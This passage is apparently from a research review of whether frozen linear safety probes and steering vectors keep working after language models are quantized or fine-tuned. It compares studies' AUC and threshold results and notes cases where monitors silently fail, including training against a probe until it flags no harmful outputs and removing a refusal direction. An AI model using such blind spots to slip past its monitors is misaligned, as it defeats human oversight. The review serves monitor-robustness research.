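Duan was surprised that the refusal-compliance probes stayed stable, because the safety adapters were explicitly trained to make the model refuse. This is less surprising given that the probes detect the difference between safe and unsafe prompts. A model can learn to respond differently to unsafe prompts without changing how it distinguishes them from safe ones.

The ranking of the probes depends on the measure. High-stakes probes had few large drops in AUC but lost the most recall at 1% false positives, 12 percentage points in the median cell. This is roughly what the bell-curve model predicts, since a fall in AUC from 0.983 to 0.969 lowers recall at that setting by about 13 points. For harmfulness, the model predicts a loss of 10 points, which matches Duan's measurement. A small loss of AUC can therefore matter a lot to someone running a guardrail with a strict limit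 on false alarms.

### What Duan's checks show

Merged and run-time adapters gave almost identical results, as expected, since the two forms differ only in rounding. The median difference in AUC was zero, and only three pairs of cells showed a large drop in one form but not the other. This confirms that the learned weights cause the damage, whether an operator merges them or applies them at run time. The 720 merged cells are therefore nearly copies of the 720 run-time cells and add little independent evidence.

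To test whether fine-tuning had erased the information or only moved it, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations for 42 cells and compared it with the frozen probe on the same test prompts. In the median case, the new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC. A linear probe can evidently still separate the two classes, but along a different direction. However, the new probe may not detect the same thing as the old one, because training will use any difference between the classes that helps to separate them. Retraining also requires new labeled activations, which aren't always available.

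In 12 cells, Duan also tested the probe on activations from the model's response instead of the end of the prompt. AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompt, so the problem is not limited to the last prompt token. The larger fall is harder to interpret because a fine-tuned model may also write different responses, which would change the text as well as the activations.

Finally, Duan trained safety adapters from three random seeds. The median change in AUC differed between them by at most 0.024, which Duan takes as evidence of a stable pattern. One unusual adapter is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. But 0.024 is about two thirds of the median loss across all LoRA cells, so another set of adapters could well have given noticeably different rates.

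### How much weight the numbers can bear

Duan reports 95% confidence intervals for the rate of large drops of 1.2% to 3.1% after quantization and 39.8% to 47.0% after run-time LoRA. These intervals are too narrow because they treat every cell as an independent trial, although the five probes in each group share most of their training prompts and all of their test prompts. If each group of five counts as one trial, the same formula gives about 0.7% to 5.3% for quantization and 36% to 52% for LoRA, which is still a very large gap.

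Even the wider intervals don't show how much the results would vary with other adapters. Apart from the seed check, all the fine-tuning results come from eight adapters, four per model. Duan used essentially one amount of training for each kind and acknowledges that rank, learning rate, number of steps and amount of data could change the outcome.

An uneven comparison weakens Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is the most damaging update. The QLoRA row contains only safety adapters, while the LoRA rows average over general, safety and privacy adapters. QLoRA's higher rate could therefore come from the 4-bit base, the choice of training data, or both. A fair test would compare the safety QLoRA adapter with the safety LoRA adapter.

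The figures for recall at 1% false positives are based on very few prompts. A dataset with 500 negative examples leaves about 150 for testing, so a 1% limit allows one false alarm. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, which leaves about 75, so the limit allows none. A threshold set on so few prompts could flag anywhere from well under 1% to more than 3% of benign traffic. The 630 cells per probe type don't solve this because they reuse the same test prompts.

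Duan's criteria for damage also use only AUC, and the recall figures depend on setting a new threshold for the updated model. A probe on a quantized model could therefore score well in both tables and still raise too many false alarms at the old threshold. The effect seems unlikely to be large if rounding errors are small and random, but an operator would have to check it separately.

### A second test with refusal probes

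Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated part of Duan's experiment. They mainly studied a new kind of probe that describes each activation by its angles to fixed examples, but they used standard linear probes as a baseline. They trained the linear probes on 315 XSTest prompts and tested them on the other 135, using the same six layers as Duan. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but only the 7B model is in Duan's benchmark.

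Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned very lightly, using 256 or 512 examples from the BeaverTails safety dataset. Half were safe requests with their original answers, and half were unsafe requests with a short stock refusal. With 256 examples, a single pass in batches of eight updates the adapter's weights only 32 times.

The table gives the average change in AUC over the six layers, in points of 0.01:

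| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| NF4 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −8.1 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −8.0 | −5.1 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −9.3 | −4.8 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −9.8 | −5.8 |

Duan found that fine-tuning damaged frozen probes more than quantization did on both models. Quantization did more damage on the 3B model than on the 7B model, and most of the 3B damage was in one of the six layers. An average over layers can hide this: an operator whose probe read that layer would have lost much more than the average of 3.6 points.

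With the same training data, QLoRA did more damage than LoRA in two of the four comparisons and less in the other two, so the results don't support the idea that QLoRA is especially harmful. In the clearest case, the 7B model with 256 examples, the drop was 8.1 points with LoRA and 4.8 with QLoRA. Doubling the training data didn't consistently increase the damage.

The real disagreement is about refusal probes. In Duan's benchmark they were the most stable kind, with large drops in at most 12% of fine-tuning cells. In seven of Bakker and Louizos's eight fine-tuning settings, the average loss was more than 5 points, enough to count as a large drop. A few very bad layers affect an average more than a median, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A single layer could have caused the 8.1-point average loss only if its AUC had fallen by 49 points, which would take a nearly perfect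 probe down to guessing.

The more likely explanation is that the adapters differed. Bakker and Louizos trained theirs on a few stock refusals, at a learning rate of 0.0002, and applied them to all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Duan's safety adapter may have changed the activations less, or in other directions. The size of an adapter's change can matter a great deal. In *The Geometric Canary* (2026), a study of how model activations drift, raising the scale of the adapter's initial weights from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the main measure of drift from 0.06% to 44.2%, with the rank fixed at 8. So an update's name and rank are poor guides to the risk to a probe, and Duan's ranking of the four probe types may not hold for other adapters.

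The same study found an average drift of 6.2% from INT4 and 2.1% from INT8 across 16 models. This agrees with the general view that 8-bit quantization is safer, but drift here measures change in the overall geometry of the activations, so it is weak evidence about any particular probe.

### Recognition of danger at 4 bits

Quantization could also damage the information a probe reads, so that even a newly trained probe would do worse. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at 16 bits, in INT8 and in INT4 (NF4) to see how well they distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming.

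Prosvirnin and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which is not a trained probe. It multiplies an activation by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, and then by the model's output matrix. The result ranks the tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce later. For each prompt, they counted how many of the top 100 tokens at each layer were on a fixed list related to safety, such as "illegal" or "cannot", and added up the counts. The AUC is the chance that a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless one. They did the same with words of compliance, such as "sure" and "step". Separately, they had the models answer 313 dangerous prompts, and a grading model scored the answers for harm.

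INT8 changed the AUC for safety words by at most 0.011 in any model. INT4 had more varied effects:

| Model | Safety words, AUC at 16 bits → INT4 | Compliance words, AUC at 16 bits → INT4 | Harmful answers at 16 bits → INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 0.503 → 0.506 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
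| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.838 → 0.850 | 90.4% → 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |

The smallest model became noticeably worse at recognizing danger, while the larger standard models lost almost none of this ability. Together with the losses on Qwen2.5-3B, this hints that small models tolerate 4-bit quantization less well. But size doesn't seem to be the only factor, because in Duan's results for Gemma-2-2B, INT8 and NF4 together caused at most 7 large drops in 240 cells.

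In Prosvirnin and colleagues' behavioral tests, the three models with the largest increases in compliance words on dangerous prompts (Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B) gave no more harmful answers in INT4 than at 16 bits, and all three refused slightly more often. These results don't support the paper's description of that increase as the main vulnerability of quantized models.

They also suggest, on weak evidence, that quantization partly undid the edit that had removed one model's refusal direction. The model's AUC for safety words rose from 0.593 to 0.679 after quantization, but this was because it produced fewer safety words on both kinds of prompt, with a larger drop on harmless prompts than on dangerous ones. It still refused none of the dangerous requests.

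*Silent Alarm* doesn't test frozen tools, because Prosvirnin and colleagues estimated a new lens matrix for each level of precision and so could have missed a change in direction. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) examined models quantized with AWQ, GPTQ and two versions of AQLM. Layer-by-layer probing showed that the models still represented true and false statements differently internally, even when a deceptive prompt led them to give false answers. However, a frozen probe would still work only if this difference remained along the direction the probe already uses.

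## Why do some probes survive heavy retraining?

The amount of retraining appears to be a poor guide to whether a probe survives it. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on a few hundred examples, and frozen probes for XSTest prompts lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos used the same prompt set but fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, and the frozen probes lost almost nothing.

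### Base-model probes on reasoning and chat models

Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat version and a version DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1.

The probes used residual-stream activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos fed in the prompts as raw text, without a chat template, so that a base model and its successors processed the same tokens. XSTest matches unsafe prompts with safe ones that use the same alarming words, for example "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos tested each probe only on kinds of prompt absent from its training set.

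In the table, θ is the rotation angle of the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Tsatsos trained the new probe on the successor itself. The share kept is the frozen probe's separation d′ divided by the new probe's.

| Base model | Successor | θ | AUC of frozen probe, base → successor | AUC of new probe | Share kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 → 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% | 82% |
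| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 → 0.872 | 0.899 | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 → 0.897 | 0.930 | 88% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 → 0.925 | 0.948 | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 → 0.903 | 0.923 | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 → 0.926 | 0.951 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 → 0.942 | 0.958 | 95% | 86% |
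| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 → 0.938 | 0.948 | 99% | 96% |

The AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. A lucky choice of layer doesn't explain this, because when Tsatsos ran a simpler difference-of-means probe at every layer of every network, the largest loss was 0.030. The result also held on OR-Bench, a benchmark that contrasts toxic requests with benign ones that sound harmful, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

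Moderate losses remain possible because XSTest has only 450 prompts, and the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to −0.045. Tsatsos says the true uncertainty is larger, because the test rounds share most of their training prompts. Agreement across four model families is better evidence than any single result.

### Why a 30° rotation costs so little

Some probes survive heavy retraining largely because a 35° rotation removes little of the available separation. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so even if the cosine rule held exactly, a frozen probe would lose less than a fifth of it.

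In all eight cases, the successors also separated safe from unsafe prompts better than their base models did. On the base Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUC of 0.899 corresponds to a separation of 1.80 standard deviations. A new probe on the chat version reached 2.34. The frozen probe captured 88% of that separation, or about 2.05, which is still more than its 1.80 on the base model.

Without that gain, the same shares would have meant losses in all eight cases, of between 0.002 and 0.030. That is close to the median loss of 0.024 that Duan found for harmfulness probes. So a good part of the apparent immunity comes from the successors being easier to read, and less from the probes being robust.

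The distilled models also kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than cos θ predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w. This would explain the excess only if activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose an update leaves the difference between the classes along w unchanged and adds a perpendicular component 58% as long. The class difference has turned by 30°, but the frozen probe separates the classes exactly as before. If activations vary equally in all directions, a new probe could use the added component to gain 15% more separation, and the frozen probe would keep 87% of the new probe's separation, as the cosine rule predicts. If activations vary twice as much in the added direction as along w, the new probe gains only 4% and the frozen probe keeps 96%.

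This explanation is plausible but untested. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because the evidence is four averages. In the chat models, the difference from cos θ was positive twice and negative twice.

Tsatsos tested whether distillation had specifically moved the harmfulness direction by building 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two halves in every possible way. The other three labels were whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it contains a capitalized word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median. The safety direction turned more than all 35 group-split directions in three of the families and less in the fourth, by only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation seems to have rotated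 directions in general by about 30°, with no special effect on harmfulness.

Another possible explanation is that the probes detect only words, which stay the same when the model changes. Tsatsos compared them with classifiers that used only the text. The best of these, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, far below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, while the base-model probes ranged from 0.669, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 0.840. The Llama probe's survival on OR-Bench is therefore weak evidence that it detects more than wording. The XSTest result is much harder to explain by wording.

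Tsatsos had also tried models that other researchers trained from these base models by reinforcement learning alone. For a given prompt, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's (an angle of at most about 1°), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Because the activations had changed so little, these models could not be used to test whether probes survive reinforcement learning, and Tsatsos left them out of the main study.

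### Probes that predict numbers

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) had earlier tested whether a different kind of probe transfers from base to chat models. They asked base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B for numbers that chat models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country. They then trained a linear regression to predict the answer from the activation at the end of a neutral sentence that only named the country. They applied this probe to the chat version and compared the probe's predictions with the answers the chat version gave when jailbroken.

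For many attributes, most clearly for countries, the base-model probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. The base-model probes often did much worse for political figures and invented names. Probes trained on the chat model were often poor in those cases too, so there may have been little to transfer.

The evidence is weaker than a direct test of a frozen classifier. Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by correlation, which doesn't change when all predictions are shifted or scaled up together, and neither does AUC. The base model and the jailbroken chat model may also give different answers, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a direction moved.

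### Request tokens and template tokens

A probe can survive at one token but lose more than half its separation a few tokens later in the same model. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

The training data was all harmless and consisted of two sets of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), one of coding instructions, one of math word problems and one of medical exam questions. Most of the models were trained with a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 1,600 examples, and 18 had full fine-tuning. Such training can still weaken a model's refusals. In 84 of the 138 models, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

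Cao and colleagues trained harmfulness probes on each original chat model at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. They froze the probes and measured how much of the original separation each one kept, taking the median over the deeper layers.

At the request's last token, the frozen probes kept 97% to 113% of their separation in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Their AUC was at least 0.9987 in every model. At the template's last token, they kept a median of 87% of their separation in models where refusal had not weakened and 38% where it had. The table compares these results with those for other probes and other prompts.

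| Median separation kept | Request token, refusal weakened | Request token, refusal kept | Template token, refusal weakened | Template token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 103% | 101% | 38% | 87% |
| New probe on each fine-tuned model | 103% | 102% | 67% | 95% |
| Frozen probe, XSTest prompts | 96% | 99% | 80% | 96% |
| Frozen probe, requests from other datasets | 84% | 94% | 46% | 89% |
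| Frozen probe for request length | 99% | 99% | 58% | 72% |

The new probes recovered only part of the loss at the template token. Some of the information had moved to another direction, and some was no longer available to a linear probe. The probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation there, so fine-tuning disturbs this token in general. But only the harmfulness probe followed refusal closely. In all eight models, its separation was lower in every version with weakened refusal than in any version without weakened refusal.

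During fine-tuning, the activations for harmful requests at the template token moved toward those for harmless requests, which stayed where they were. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. Even before fine-tuning, the template probes behaved like measures of the model's inclination to refuse. They flagged 47% to 83% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts, while the request probes flagged 1% to 6%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the change at this token may accompany the weaker refusals without causing them.

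Where refusal weakened, the activations at the request token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, and by up to 1.5 times that distance. But they moved in directions that hardly affected the score.

The near-perfect results at the request token are partly due to easy data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and a probe can learn to tell the datasets apart. On requests from datasets the probes had never seen, their AUC started at 0.83 to 0.96, and where refusal weakened, they lost 16% of their separation even at the request token.

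### Token position

Token position is the most directly tested explanation for why these results conflict with the frequent failures after small adapters, because Cao and colleagues compared two positions in the same models on the same requests. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, which belongs to the template, while Tsatsos averaged over the end of the request and used no template. The probes that failed often were therefore at the more fragile position.

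The effect is also large enough that it could account for the drops Duan found. Duan's median harmfulness probe started at an AUC of 0.946. If it kept 89% of its separation, as the template probes did on unfamiliar requests when refusal held up, its AUC would fall to about 0.92. If it kept 46%, as they did when refusal weakened, its AUC would fall to about 0.77. Duan's many large drops are well within that range. But Duan did not probe the same models at the last token of the request, so it is still a conjecture that doing so would have prevented the failures.

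Position can't easily explain Bakker and Louizos's result. On XSTest prompts, the template probes kept a median of 80% of their separation where refusal weakened. A 20% loss of separation would lower a probe's AUC of 0.99 by about 2 points, not 8 to 10.

### Averaging and the chat template

Averaging over tokens doesn't seem to explain why some probes survive. When Cao and colleagues averaged over all tokens of the request, the frozen probe kept 90% to 102% of its separation, slightly less than at the last request token alone. Averaging may still help by diluting a fragile template token, but none of these studies isolated that effect.

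Raw text isn't necessary either. The request probes in Cao and colleagues' tests survived even though the models received normal chat formatting. Raw text may still have helped in Tsatsos's experiment, since a chat model given text without its usual markers may behave more like its base. A test of this would run the same probe and the same update with and without the template. In one of Shire and Kim's pairs, the base version of OLMo-2-7B and its first fine-tuned version, the format changed along with the weights. The AUC rose from 0.973 to 0.976 and false positives at the old threshold rose almost sixfold, but they can't say how much of that came from the template.

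### The property and the starting model

Duan tested four kinds of probe on the same updates, so the differences in their AUC losses were measured directly. Some of those differences arise because the probes started at different AUCs. The median AUC before the update was 0.993 for refusal-compliance, 0.983 for high stakes, 0.946 for harmfulness and 0.848 for privacy. When the median losses are converted into separation, the probes kept roughly 92%, 88%, 88% and 69% of their original separation, respectively. These figures are rough because they pool quantization with fine-tuning, but they suggest that only privacy probes are clearly more fragile and that the other three are about equally robust.

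A probe that starts with an AUC near 1 can lose much of its separation while its AUC barely drops. The template probes in Cao and colleagues' study never fell below an AUC of 0.981, although many lost more than half their separation. By comparison, a probe that starts at 0.95 and keeps 38% of its separation falls to 0.73.

It is less certain why harmfulness survives so well. Models may learn the distinction in pretraining, and later training may put little pressure on them to remove it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. After chat models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, the frozen probes' ranking of prompts largely survived, though their thresholds often failed. Base models without any safety training also separated the same prompts almost as well as the chat versions. Shrivastava and Holtzman's results for countries fit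 this explanation too. Neither study tests whether a property learned later, or only weakly, is more fragile.

The starting model may matter as well. Tsatsos's probes gained because chat training and distillation made base models easier to read. Duan's probes began on chat models, and retraining the probes after the update recovered the lost AUC but typically brought no extra gain. This suggests that updates to base models may be safer for AUC. The pattern may be reversed for thresholds. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission from October 2026 on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, in which updates to already post-trained models moved a frozen threshold less than updates to base models did.

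### Training on the probed property

Fine-tuning on safety data disturbs a harmfulness probe's threshold more than general fine-tuning does, at least in one model. Shire and Kim trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on two safety datasets, with the same settings and number of steps. After 100 steps, the false-positive rate at the old threshold typically missed its target by a factor of 1.4 for Alpaca, and by factors of 6.7 and 4.6 for the safety datasets. The factors were larger after only 25 steps (1.6, 14 and 10), another sign that more training doesn't mean more damage. One of the safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, but the other showed the same pattern.

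Even so, none of the nine adapters lowered the mean AUC of these five probes, which averaged over all tokens, by as much as 0.05. Bakker and Louizos's adapters caused larger losses. Training on stock refusals may have changed the representation of unsafe prompts more sharply, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of safety data.

Fine-tuning can damage a probe even when it doesn't target the behavior the probe detects. In Cao and colleagues' study, training OLMo-2-13B on math word problems raised its harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points and left its template probe with about 20% of its original separation, the lowest figure for any adapter they tested. Duan's safety adapters did target refusal, yet they left refusal-compliance probes comparatively stable.

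Training a model directly against a probe is the extreme case. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the scores of harmful outputs fell below the frozen probe's threshold until it flagged none of them, but harmful and harmless outputs remained separable.

### AUC and fixed thresholds

Tsatsos, Duan, and Bakker and Louizos all measured AUC, so the choice between AUC and a fixed threshold can't explain why their results differ. The choice still matters to an operator, because a probe can raise more false alarms at a fixed threshold even when its AUC barely changes. At the default threshold of a 50% estimated probability of harm, Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUC had fallen by at most 0.015.

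Two studies of the change from the base Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version show a similar discrepancy. Shire and Kim report that Das and Fioretto found probes lost accuracy at most layers. The AUC of Shire and Kim's own probe rose slightly, from 0.909 to 0.913, but its false positives at the old threshold rose by about 60%. The studies used different probes, but their findings are compatible because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold.

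Cao and colleagues also found that where refusal had weakened, the template probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, but at its old threshold it missed a median of 39% of the harmful ones. The probe at the last token of the request missed at most 3% at its old threshold.

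## Do steering vectors still work on a quantized model?

Someone who wants to steer a quantized model can either extract a new vector by running contrasting prompts through that model or reuse a vector stored at full precision (usually 16 bits). An experiment with new vectors shows whether steering works on the quantized model, but not whether the stored vector still works. The difference between new and stored vectors is largest for quantizers that rotate the residual stream, because a stored vector should fail there unless someone rotates it too.

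Steering kept working under INT8 and NF4 quantization in two studies. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted new vectors at each precision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, applied stored vectors to quantized versions of two models with about 2 billion parameters, but the evidence on stored vectors covers only one behavior.

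### Comparing costs at equal effect

A dose-response curve plots the effect against the steering strength α. When Bhandari and Wade steered Qwen2.5-7B toward longer answers, the median answer grew from 203 tokens without steering to 258 at α = 40. At α = 60 and above, some answers did not end properly.

Strong steering also makes the model worse at other tasks. Suppose quantization halves the effect of a vector at α = 40. The vector would probably also do less damage at that strength. Comparing the original and quantized models at equal strength would then make steering look less harmful on the quantized model, when it had only become weaker.

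Makarov's full-precision results on Granite-3.1-2B show that this choice can reverse a conclusion. Makarov compared a difference-of-means vector for reducing toxicity with a more elaborate method. At a steering strength of α = 3, the elaborate method's text had 17% higher perplexity, which suggests worse text, but 61% less toxicity. The difference-of-means vector needed a strength of about 4.4 to reach the same toxicity, and at equal toxicity the elaborate method had 12.5% lower perplexity.

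Bhandari and Wade therefore compared costs at equal effect. They took the largest effect on the full-precision model and set a target, usually half of it. For each version of the model, they found the strength α* at which that version's own curve reached the target, and calculated

cost = accuracy(0) − accuracy(α*)

where accuracy is the share of about 200 math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark that the model solves. They had first planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but it turned out to be blind to the strength. They steered only the last token at each step, so a question that the model answers in one step receives only one push. MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength, whereas steering all tokens lowered it from 0.80 to 0.36.

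The change in α* also matters to an operator who keeps the old strength rather than retuning it to match effects. For sentiment, the quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision strength. At 0.74, the old strength would be 35% higher than necessary. The ratios were not consistently above or below 1, so part of the spread is probably measurement noise.

### New vectors on quantized models

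Bhandari and Wade calculated each steering vector as the difference in mean activations between contrasting texts, at a layer halfway through the model. They repeated the procedure five times with fresh samples. They steered sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, and answer length in those three models and Gemma-2-9B.

At full precision, steering sentiment lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. The table shows how much larger the drop was on the quantized models at equal steering effect, in percentage points with 90% intervals. A negative number means that steering lowered accuracy less than it did at full precision.

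| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

The researchers had decided in advance to call two effects equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 3 points of zero. The pooled INT8 result meets that standard, and the pooled NF4 result is inconclusive. No single model's result is precise enough to meet it. The planned test required twelve combinations of model and behavior, but the researchers had only three, so they present the INT8 equivalence as descriptive.

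The pooled NF4 figure combines results that differ in direction. Under NF4, the performance loss from steering was slightly larger on Qwen and Llama but 8 points smaller on Mistral. For someone running Llama under NF4, the Llama row is more relevant than the pooled figure, and it is consistent with an additional loss of almost 8 points.

Mistral is unusual because NF4 alone damaged it badly. Its GSM8K score without steering fell from 0.545 at full precision to 0.480 under INT8 and 0.365 under NF4. A separate set of runs gave almost the same drop. The other three models lost only 2 to 5 points under NF4.

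Bhandari and Wade suggest that steering lowered Mistral's accuracy less under NF4 partly because the quantized model had less accuracy left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation. If steering lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points at full precision and by 8 points less under NF4, it must have raised the NF4 model's accuracy by roughly 3 to 6 points, and a low starting score wouldn't explain a gain. Quantization itself hurt this model much more than steering did, which the difference between the two steering effects doesn't show.

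Answer length changed with α in broadly the same way at all three precisions. As α increased above zero, answers gradually grew longer until some reached the 2,048-token limit. Negative α shortened answers by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before more negative values abruptly produced empty output.

The range of strengths without such failures was about ±200 for Gemma, ±40 for Qwen, −6 to +8 for Llama and ±4 for Mistral. Most of this variation comes from the size of the activations. The strength α multiplied a vector of length one, while the residual stream had an average length of 403 in Gemma and 9.4 in Llama. As a share of the stream's average length, the limits were about 50% for Gemma, 15% for Qwen, 64% to 85% for Llama and 38% for Mistral. Llama and Mistral failed only about one step of the tested grid beyond their limits, so a small shift in the curve could matter there.

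The equal-effect method didn't work for length as Bhandari and Wade had planned it. It used the largest change as its reference point, which was often the collapse to empty answers, so α* lay between a strength at which some answers didn't fail and one at which they all did. Once they excluded strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed, steering lost between 0.6 and 2.3 points at full precision. Llama under INT8 still lost 23 points on average, with a standard deviation of 33, and they don't claim equivalence for length.

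### How far the direction moves

Comparing vectors extracted before and after quantization gives indirect evidence of whether a stored vector still works. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, vectors extracted from the quantized models using the same texts had a cosine similarity to the full-precision vectors of 0.989 to 0.998 under INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 under NF4. The lowest value, for Llama, corresponds to an angle of 19°. If the new vector points in the right direction, adding the stored one at strength α would still push activations by 0.945α in that direction, but also by 0.33α at right angles to it.

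Two studies measured the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B and simulated quantization.

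| Study | Direction | Cosine at 8 bits | Cosine at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and Wade | Sentiment and length, 7–9B models | 0.989–0.998 | 0.945–0.990 (NF4) |
| Makarov | Toxicity, 2B models | At least 0.9998 | 0.993–0.996 (NF4) |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Refusal, 7B and 8B models | 0.996 and 0.99 | Not measured |
| Varshney | Refusal, 1.5B model | 0.9999 | 0.965 (simulated INT4) |

Chhabra and Khalili also found cosines of 0.996 and 0.994 under AWQ. They give a compression rate of 50% for every method, so these models presumably used 8 bits, although AWQ more often uses 4. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, changed the direction much more, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.90. The best layer and token position for extracting the direction stayed the same after quantization. Chhabra and Khalili extracted a new direction from each compressed model and didn't test whether the full-precision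 direction could steer the quantized ones.

Varshney points out that such cosines are hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the vectors are. A difference of means comes from a limited number of prompts, and different prompts give a slightly different vector. If you split the prompts into two halves and extract a vector from each, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²))

where n is the number of prompts per class before the split, d is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations of a single coordinate. With 256 prompts per class, Varshney measured cosines between halves of 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer. A cosine of 0.99 after quantization may therefore be no worse than the effect of choosing other prompts.

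Chhabra and Khalili's description of their method mentions 128 training prompts per class, although Varshney argues that nobody can judge their 0.996 because they don't report the number of prompts behind it. With 128 prompts per class, the formula gives between 0.967 and 0.987, depending on how one applies Varshney's measured ρ to a wider model. By that rough estimate, quantization changed the refusal direction less than switching to other prompts would have.

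In Varshney's own test, 4-bit quantization does seem to have rotated the steering direction by more than sampling noise would explain. The 4-bit and full-precision directions had a cosine similarity of 0.965, compared with 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005) between directions computed from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model. But the angle is only 15°, so a stored full-precision vector would keep about 96% of its strength along the 4-bit model's direction.

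A quantized model's behavior can change even when a direction is well preserved. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. At 16 bits, the trained models named the panda as their favorite animal with a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with 17% for control models. Quantizing the trained models to 4 bits raised this to 61–67% with HQQ and lowered it to 28–30% with NF4, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%.

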